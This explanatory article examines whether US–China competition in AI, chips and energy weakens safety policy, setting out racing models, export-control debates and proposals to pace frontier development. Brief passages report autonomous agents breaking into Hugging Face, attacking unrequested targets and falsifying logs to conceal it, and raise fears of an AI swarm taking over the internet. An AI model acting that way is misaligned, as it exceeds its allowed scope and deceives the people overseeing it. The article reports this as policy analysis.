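# US–China competition in AI, manufacturing and energy, and its effect on safety policy

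## The rivalry and the claim that it weakens safeguards

The United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI), the factories that make chips and machines, and the electricity that runs the computers. Many researchers, politicians and people in the industry say this rivalry pushes governments to relax safeguards. A safeguard is any rule or practice that aims to prevent harm, whether it comes from a law, a government agency or a company's policy. Safety policy covers the safeguards that governments and companies apply to AI, along with the nuclear, environmental and military safeguards that building AI infrastructure involves.

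The claim that the rivalry weakens safeguards depends largely on whether the two countries are racing, meaning that each speeds up because it fears the other will get there first. Countries can compete for years without racing, as they do over cars or steel. American officials often use the word "race". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Whether the Chinese government is in that race, a different one, or none is disputed.

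### Models, chips, factories and power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make one by running a training program on thousands of specialised chips, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts text and performs tasks well. The finished model needs similar chips to produce each answer. Engineers call the processing power used for training and running models compute. Most of it is in data centres, large buildings full of chips with their own power supply and cooling. A country's lead in AI usually means how many months its best models are ahead.

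AI depends on manufacturing and electricity because it runs on chips. Chip factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and AI chips also need fast memory and packaging that joins the parts into one unit. Data centres need enough power to run the chips, so competition over AI also leads to disputes about permits for power lines. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats all this as one system: energy limits how much hardware a country can use, trade rules determine which hardware its companies can buy, and wide use of the models brings in data for building the next ones. According to the bank, American officials have been slow to retaliate against China while American industry still depends on Chinese critical minerals.

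Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most mental work, though definitions vary between countries as well as companies. The AI policy publication Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide application more than an endpoint. The dominant view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that ever more compute will produce AGI, but several prominent Chinese scientists think a system would first need a body to act in the physical world. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has called AI in general "super intelligence" (SI), a phrase that elsewhere means AI well beyond human ability. Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication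 channel* (2026).

The terms "export controls" and "preemption" come up constantly. Export controls are American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services to China. The Commerce Department puts an item on a control list and requires a licence to ship it to a given country or for a given use. For some buyers, officials refuse licences by default. The rules can also cover goods that foreign companies make and work that American citizens do abroad. Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws, which matters because several proposed American safeguards for AI are state laws. "Floor" preemption sets a national minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, while broader preemption would override them.

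JPMorganChase sorts government policy into running faster and playing defence. An export control is defence, because it is meant to slow the other side, and it does not change the tests that an American company runs on its own model. The worry that the rivalry weakens safeguards is mostly about policies for running faster.

### From the 2017 plan to the Shenzhen summit

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition. It also warned of safety risks and set 2025 as the date for a first set of AI laws and for the ability to assess and control the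 technology's security. People in American defence and technology circles responded immediately to China's ambition to lead, and some compared the moment to the space race.

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials justified the restrictions by citing China's weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance of its own citizens. One of them added that China sought to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal it had set five years earlier.

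The next month the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made frontier models familiar to the public. Senior people in the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI, and according to Transformer, the idea spread among them that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. (Transformer's main funder also paid for two of the research centres whose influence the article describes.) JPMorganChase likewise attributes the administration's emphasis on defence to a belief that a Chinese AGI would have irreversible consequences.

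In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the safe development of AI. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came closer to American models than many had thought possible. Three days later the White House issued *Executive Order 14179—Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to *Executive Order*, Gilbert's (2025) summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, the order directed officials to review existing AI policies and change or revoke those that inhibit innovation. The AI Action Plan followed in July.

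In 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The rivalry continued throughout, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in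 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The claim in four links

The claim that rivalry weakens safeguards sounds like a single statement, but it strings together four:

1. The United States and China are close rivals for the same prize.
2. Officials believe that safeguards cost their country the lead.
3. That belief changes what they decide.
4. The changed decisions make harm more likely.

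If each link in the chain has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has a probability of about 41 per cent. That figure is a little too low because officials act on what they believe, and a mistaken belief in a close race can lead them to loosen a rule just as a correct one can. If the race is real, dropping a safeguard might give the country some lead. If it is imaginary, the country loses the safeguard's protection and gains nothing.

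Comparing the two countries' models, chips, factories and power supply over time shows how close they are. It is harder to establish whether they are competing for the same prize, because two governments can be near each other on every measure and still want different things. The American goal is clear from the Action Plan, quoted in Asia Times, which states that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and expects economic and military benefits to follow. China's budgets and conduct are better evidence of its goals than its plans and slogans. Transformer notes that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which it would need to do for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. JPMorganChase sees the American strategy as a bet on the most capable models and the Chinese one as a bet on putting AI to use everywhere, yet it still calls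 the contest a two-country race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued at a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief may matter more than the exact gap for predicting behaviour.

Much of what officials have said publicly against AI safeguards concerns the harm of regulation in general. Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* quotes Vice President JD Vance's 2025 warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Trump has vowed to block international rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Neither objection depends on competition with China. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, tied his objection more closely to the rivalry when he said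 that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". His complaint is about an unequal burden, which suggests testing other objections by asking whether the official would accept the rule if Chinese companies had to follow an equivalent one. An official who would still reject it is not really objecting because of the US lead over China.

The last link, from losing a safeguard to greater risk, depends on what the safeguard was doing. If companies ignored it, or kept up the practice after the rule was gone, its removal changed little. Incidents are weaker evidence for this link than they seem. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. That is good evidence of a hazard, but it would support the claim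 only if a particular safeguard that would have stopped the agents had been dropped for fear of China. Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. If he is right, a rule that slowed American laboratories could also raise risk, and any estimate of the harm from dropping the rule has to subtract that added risk.

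### Citing a rival and being moved by one

The link from belief to decision is the hardest to show, because the most readily available evidence is that officials and executives constantly mention China, and this is weak evidence. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that everyone in Washington knows the trick: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, people who want a rule gone for other reasons, such as profit or a dislike of regulation, will mention China too, so the mention doesn't show whether China influenced their decision. The habit dates back to at least 2017, when, by an account that Transformer takes from *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded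 that it was a sales pitch.

Competition with China is also used to justify opposite policies. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter export controls on chips so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and argues that America wins by spreading its technology across the world. Competition alone therefore cannot explain which argument an administration follows. Something else must also influence the choice, such as a theory about AGI, commercial interest or the views of the official in charge.

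Timing can rule out some causes. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order, but Trump had revoked it the day R1 appeared. R1 could be used to defend the revocation afterwards, but it is hard to see how the model could have prompted the decision. Whether an order mentions a rival country proves little about why it was issued. The stated purposes of Executive Order 14179 are American leadership and freedom from "ideological bias". No rival country is named among them, but the drafters may still have had China in mind.

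Better evidence would come from drafts and internal memos that officials did not write for an audience, and from testimony by people who were present when decisions were made. The news site Axios provided some evidence of this kind in January 2025, when it reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China". But those conversations best explain the chip controls, which do not relax a safeguard. The most telling case would be an official who supported a particular safeguard and then dropped it after learning something new about Chinese progress, while lobbying, party control and the economy stayed the same. Comparisons with other fields would also help. If a government loosens rules just as readily in fields without a Chinese competitor, rivalry explains less of what it does in AI. Companies need the same scrutiny, since a laboratory that cuts its testing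 short may be afraid of a competitor in its own country.

People who debate this claim fall roughly into three groups. Supporters of moving fast, including the Trump administration, argue that the United States must stay ahead because a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than the risks of speed. Others argue that the race itself is the danger, because each country's fear of the other leads it to build and release systems before anyone knows how to control them. A third group argues that the race is largely an American idea, which technology companies have promoted for their own benefit, while the Chinese government has mostly been trying to use AI in its economy.

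## The case for moving fast to stay ahead of China

A person can believe that AI is dangerous and still want the United States to build it as quickly as possible. The reasoning depends on four premises: leadership in AI brings lasting military and economic power, the American lead is small enough to lose, safeguards slow the United States more than China, and Chinese dominance of AI would be worse than the harm from hurrying. Someone who accepts all four can oppose even a well-designed safeguard if it causes enough delay.

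### Power that lasts

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that use abroad. He wanted Western companies to build AI as fast as they can, and governments to use existing laws against people who misuse it.

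The White House turned similar reasoning into policy with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which compares the contest to the space race. The plan's economic argument is about the ecosystem of chips, models, software and developers. Companies that write software for one maker's chips find it costly to switch, so a maker that wins customers early can keep them even after it loses its lead in quality. Revenue from those customers pays for more compute to build better models, which attract more customers. The military argument is that one general-purpose model can help find flaws in an enemy's software, sort intelligence and guide drones, so a country that falls behind in AI could fall behind in many kinds of warfare at once.

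Both mechanisms are plausible, but the space race is an awkward precedent for them. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit but did not gain lasting dominance in space.

The plan also contains more safeguards than its language about dominance suggests. It directs agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. But it calls for research into how models work and how to control them, government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. Few of these safeguards would delay a model's release, which may be why officials who want to move fast could accept them.

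### A small lead and rules that bind one side

OpenAI set out the case in detail in March 2025, in response to a White House request for proposals for its AI Action Plan. The company cited DeepSeek as proof that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It argued that an authoritarian government can gather data, energy and talent quickly, while American companies faced 781 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year. It asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with it on security. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument because it wanted fewer rules, though the argument could still be correct.

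OpenAI's best example was copyright. It argued that Chinese developers would train on the world's books and articles whatever American courts decided. A strict American rule would therefore hold back American developers while doing little for authors. This asymmetry is real, but it does not extend to every safeguard. A rule about how companies train models binds only developers within a government's reach, but a rule about which models companies may sell in California applies to Chinese and American sellers alike.

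How much a rule reduces the American lead also depends on whether it causes a one-time delay or a continuing slowdown. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries improve at the same pace. A test that delays every American release by two weeks would reduce the lead to about five and a half months and keep it there. A rule that slows all American research by 10 per cent would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. If the decisive moment came after three years, the United States would still get there first, by 2.4 months. The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American work. They can read American research and train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a method called distillation, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

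Trump has undercut the premise that the US lead in AI is small. He said twice in one week in January 2026 that the country was far ahead, though PolitiFact's check of the claim cited experts and industry leaders who put Chinese models only a few months behind. He repeated that the United States leads "by a lot" in an interview with his former lawyer Michael Cohen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. If he is right, the country has room for more safeguards than his officials suggest. Supporters of speed could reply that a large lead can vanish quickly, but they would need evidence of how quickly past leads have vanished.

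### Comparing a Chinese victory with an accident

The last premise compares two dangers, and a little algebra shows what it requires. Let *p* be how much a safeguard raises the chance that China comes to dominate AI, and *D* how bad that would be. Let *q* be how much the safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and *C* how bad the catastrophe would be. Dropping the safeguard makes sense if

*p* × *D* > *q* × *C*

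Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, and a catastrophe would be five times as bad as Chinese dominance. The safeguard is then worth keeping unless it raises China's chance of dominating by more than 10 percentage points. Few single rules seem likely to do that. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would consider it far more than five times as bad as Chinese dominance, which makes the case for speed harder to defend.

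Supporters of speed have two answers. Andreessen gave the first when he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, which makes *q* close to zero for that danger. The second is more persuasive because it does not require AI to be safe. If China will build the same systems anyway, American restraint changes which country controls them but does not remove the danger. *q* is then small because a catastrophe that starts in a Chinese laboratory would reach Americans too. This answer assumes that China would press ahead at nearly the same speed while the United States held back. It is much weaker if Chinese developers depend on American advances, or if the Chinese government would accept similar limits.

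### Trump's CBS interview

Trump gave the second answer on CBS's *60 Minutes* on November 8, 2026 (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). Republicans had lost the House and Senate that week, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), and Trump had said he was open to working with Democrats.

*US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, in The Indian Express, quotes Trump as saying of AI safety, "I don't mind guardrails," but he would not accept regulations that put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. When Douthat mentioned that some heads of AI companies put the chance of the technology destroying humanity at 10 per cent, Trump replied that China would have the technology and that the risk was less real than people claim, according to Lautier's French account, *Trump veut bien des garde-fous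 pour l'IA*. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* also quotes him as saying, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

He also said that China is about a year behind, that whoever wins will hold enormous power, and that losing would mean giving up a large source of revenue, according to Arab 48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). The interview therefore contains every premise of the argument for speed, though the argument does not require a lead as large as a year.

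Trump's claim that China "has no guardrails" is wrong, since China has binding rules for AI services. Douthat objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law. He had already told Fox News in September that "President Xi is the guardrail", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. If Xi has that much power, he could also slow China's AI projects and keep its side of an agreement, which weakens Trump's argument that China will press ahead whatever the United States does.

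The guardrails Trump has described so far would do little to slow developers. In the CBS interview he said that the Justice Department could manage the risk, and that he had told the head of one large AI company to get ready for prison. He told Fox that the biggest guardrail was having people who are "just as smart", and cited his administration's ban on government work with Anthropic, which a federal judge had ruled illegal. Penalties of this kind come after a company has done something wrong, so they don't delay a release. Trump did not say whether he would accept a required test before release, which would. Lautier notes that Trump had already sent the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and concludes that he accepts only guardrails that have not yet been written.

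Even so, Trump's tone had changed. Financial Express reports that in September he told an audience in Los Angeles, over the phone of Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax". His view of China was much the same in both months, so it can't explain why he became more open to guardrails. The election defeat is a more likely reason, although AI incidents over the summer may also have influenced him.

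### Denying chips or selling them

People who want America to win disagree about chip exports, as the dispute between Amodei and Nvidia shows. One side favours denial, or keeping chips from China, because it expects the first country to reach AGI to win. The other favours diffusion, or selling American chips and models as widely as possible, because it thinks the winner will be the country whose technology the world uses.

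Kaiser Kuo, who hosts a podcast on China, told thinkbigpicture in *Chips, spies and a lame duck* that hawks typically define winning as building AI that improves itself by writing its own code and leaves the other country far behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out the reasoning in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and to arrive around 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies would have such systems first. They could then use those systems to help build better ones, so a temporary lead might become a lasting one. On this view, no amount of revenue from selling chips to China could make up for weakening that lead when it matters most.

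David Sacks argued nearly the opposite in a post on X in August 2025. He wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and none was pulling away. If none does, the countries are competing over whose technology people use, rather than who reaches AGI first. A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Huang also supported selling chips to China, and according to thinkbigpicture he favoured open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Huang resigned in November 2026 during a scandal that included allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through a firm in Singapore.

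The choice between denial and diffusion depends partly on whether self-improving AI arrives before China can make chips as good as Nvidia's. Suppose China needs eight years. If self-improving AI arrives in three, denial keeps the chips out of China during the years that matter. If it arrives in fifteen, or never, denial will have given Chinese chipmakers a home market without their strongest competitor, and they may use the profits to compete abroad. Diffusion works only if Chinese buyers stay dependent on American chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, which suggests the government would rather end that dependence.

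The Action Plan combines the policies by proposing to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries while enforcing the controls on China more strictly. The two wings still disagree about China itself and about countries that buy from both the United States and China. Trump has moved between the two positions. In November 2025 he said that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips, which at the time meant Nvidia's Blackwell line, according to The Washington Times (2025). By January his administration had loosened some of the rules on sales to China, as PolitiFact noted.

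The strength of the case against safeguards also depends on what winning means. If the first country to reach self-improving AI gains a lasting advantage, a delay of a few months could be decisive. But systems close to that point would also be the most dangerous yet built, so testing them would matter more than ever. If winning means market share, the systems are less frightening, but a few months of testing make little difference in a contest that lasts decades, and customers might prefer a product that someone has checked. Someone who wants to drop safeguards to protect the lead tends to need both the calm about risks that Sacks's picture supports and the urgency about China that Amodei's supports, and the two pictures do not fit together well.

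Export controls on chips can even support keeping safeguards, because if they widen the American lead, laboratories have more time to test their models before China catches up. Amodei has defended the controls and also led the call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier". Financial Express reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined that call. Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI, Altman's company, had warned that the American lead was narrowing.

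### Which premises evidence can test

Whether Chinese dominance would be worse than an AI catastrophe depends on people's values and on forecasts of both outcomes, so no measurement can settle it. The other premises are easier to check. Researchers can measure the lead by counting the months between an American model's release and the first Chinese model that matches it, and repeat the count after each new release. They can also look for the effect of rules on that lead. If a safeguard slows the leader, American releases should be delayed by more than usual after it takes effect, and the gap with China should narrow.

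How long past leads lasted is evidence of whether a new one would last. A PBS interviewer asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether DeepSeek's success pointed to one of the eight scenarios he had published for the AI contest, in which a country that falls behind can catch up without much trouble. If followers have kept catching up within months, being first has so far given only months of advantage. Supporters of denial can answer that self-improving AI would break the pattern. The early sign would be the leader's research speeding up as its own models do more of the work, while its rivals fall further behind with each release. The diffusion wing's case can be judged by what share of the world's developers and data centres use American chips and models, and by whether customers stay when a Chinese alternative costs less.

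## The case that racing makes AI less safe

Critics of racing think much of the danger of AI comes from the race itself, while supporters of speed tend to treat it as a property of the technology. The critics argue that a developer with a rival close behind has a reason to skip precautions it would take if it had no competitors. This can happen even when every developer would prefer to be careful, as shown by a short mathematical model from 2013 that researchers still build on.

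### Why a close rival makes the leader cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's *s* is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

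Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The second team has nothing to gain from overtaking as long as

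*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

If the leader chose a higher safety level than this, the second team would overtake it. If it chose a lower one, it would be taking extra risks in a race that it was already winning. It therefore chooses exactly *d*/*e*, or full safety once *d* is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. A few values show how much the lead and the enmity matter:

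| Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |

In the first row, the second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.05, which would be worth about 0.05 to it. Holding back is worth 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

Only the ratio of the lead to the enmity matters, so halving the enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. The model therefore supports both export controls, which aim to widen the lead, and diplomacy, which can lower the enmity. But the two policies can work against each other. If a policy raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and angers the rival enough to raise its enmity from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety level stays at 0.5. The model gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's, because the second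 team decides whether to overtake. If the United States is ahead, the relevant enmity is how much the Chinese government would mind an American victory.

The formula measures the lead by how much safety the second team would have to give up to catch up, rather than in months. A six-month lead is large if skipping every test saves a week, but small if it saves a year. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where skipping safety work gains little.

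Enmity also depends on how bad people think a catastrophe would be. If they think it would be five times as bad as losing to China, enmity is only 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety. The danger is greatest when governments think losing the race would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

Extra rivals usually make a disaster more likely. Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals', capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1. Two teams would then take every precaution, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 per cent of the time. American laboratories race one another as well as Chinese ones, so better relations with China would remove only part of the pressure to cut corners on safety.

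### When information or safety research raises the risk

Information can also make a race more dangerous. In the two-team version of that last example, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if both know both capabilities. A team without this information sets its precautions for an average race, but a team that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

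Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) concluded in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology compete less if they discover a wide gap between them and harder if they discover a narrow one. They also concluded that the race is usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more to who wins. By this reasoning, the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 may have added to the danger by showing both governments how close the two countries were. Inspections carry the same risk, since an inspector checking whether a laboratory is keeping its promises may also learn how advanced its work is.

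*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard that is both capable and very hostile may use it while still behind.

Safety research can increase the risk of a disaster if it persuades a government to use a system it would otherwise have avoided. Suppose a government refuses to use a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster but would accept 10 per cent. Research that halves the danger raises the actual risk from zero to 10 per cent, because the government now uses the system. If the government would have used the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 10. Whether safety research helps in a race therefore depends on how many risky systems governments are currently choosing not to use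 because of the danger, and nobody has a good count of those.

### Whether fear of disaster slows the racers

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when two self-interested states would stop building superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses or races. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI. They chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of AI researchers, though median forecasts for extinction are often nearer 5 per cent.

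The outcome depends on how the cost of a catastrophe compares with the value of winning safely. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology. The formulas in the preprint then give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
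- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government can therefore make a pause easier by promising to share the benefits of AI, even if nobody's view of the danger changes.

In this model, widening the lead makes a race less dangerous but a joint pause harder to reach, an effect the simpler formula misses. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides behaved alike, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses, but the laggard races because doing so roughly triples its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race. Two equal rivals with the same fears could have agreed to pause and avoided the risk altogether. *The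 IAEA Solution* models pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. It similarly finds that when the prize is large, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them falls within a certain range.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic result. Tan models two developers that each decide when to release AGI, which becomes safer the longer they wait. A disaster would hurt both equally, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares going first with letting its rival go first. A greater fear of disaster therefore does not delay the point at which they rush. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which they race even though the expected result is a loss.

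*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes shrinking that region by making developers individually liable and using a voluntary fund to speed up safety research. Liability matters because a cost that falls only on whoever caused the disaster no longer cancels out.

The two models reach different conclusions about fear because their assumptions about restraint differ. In Roussel's model, a state that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe, whereas in Tan's, a developer that waits lets its rival release an equally dangerous system. Trump's argument that China will have the technology anyway rests on the same assumption as Tan's model.

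### Deregulation and the risk of war

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the case without game theory. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He rejects the three assumptions behind this belief: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down, and that racing without safeguards makes a country more secure.

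He disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. An advantage that disappears so quickly is not worth a permanent loss of safeguards. But fast copying also limits what safeguards can achieve. A rule that stops an American model from helping someone make a biological weapon does little good once anyone can download an equally capable foreign model that has no such rule.

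Abiri disputes the second, arguing that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating carmakers like Tesla and BYD. This fits badly with the formal models, because if precautions don't slow development, developers have no reason to skip them, even in a race. His argument works best as a reply to officials who assume that every rule will make the country lose its lead. Safeguards that do slow developers, such as long tests before release, still need a defence based on the harm they prevent.

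He answers the third assumption by looking at three periods. In the near term, he expects weaker rules to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation. Later, weaker rules would make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually lead governments to deploy AGI that nobody can control. Each government drops its rules because of the other, and both become less secure.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race threatens the United States in three ways: China could overtake it, the rivalry could turn into a war, and humanity could lose control of the AI. War becomes more likely partly because military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that is falling behind might even automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities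 are also harder to measure than stocks of missiles and planes, so both sides could enter a conflict expecting to win.

A country might also fear that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this. But even a mistaken fear could make a government quicker to strike first. This is a serious problem for any plan to make the race safer by widening the American lead, because a country that is behind could attack before the leader becomes too strong. The 2013 model leaves out this possibility and lets a laggard only cut corners or give up.

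Some critics of an AI race don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet. If they are right, American policy meant to guard against such a rival could create one. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to improve AI safety, both on its own and with other countries.

### Using a lead to slow down

Many people who build frontier models share some of these worries. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to IFP, a technology policy think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research (the use of AI systems to develop better ones) through international coordination. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. The request suggests that they don't expect their employers to manage a slowdown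 alone.

The number of signatures shows that the worry is common in the industry, but not that it is justified. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) assessed the letter's claims and found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but less clear evidence on how much automation would speed up AI or whether it would cause severe risks. It still favours some preparation, partly because a political backlash could produce badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres.

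In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked developers to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling dangerous ones. He now wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

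His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. That step matters for the formal argument because outside evaluators would let each company see whether its rivals were taking the promised precautions.

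Amodei also wants democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He would withhold advanced chips and crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds limits on chipmaking equipment and better protection against model theft. The idea is to build a lead and give up part of it to improve safety. But Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

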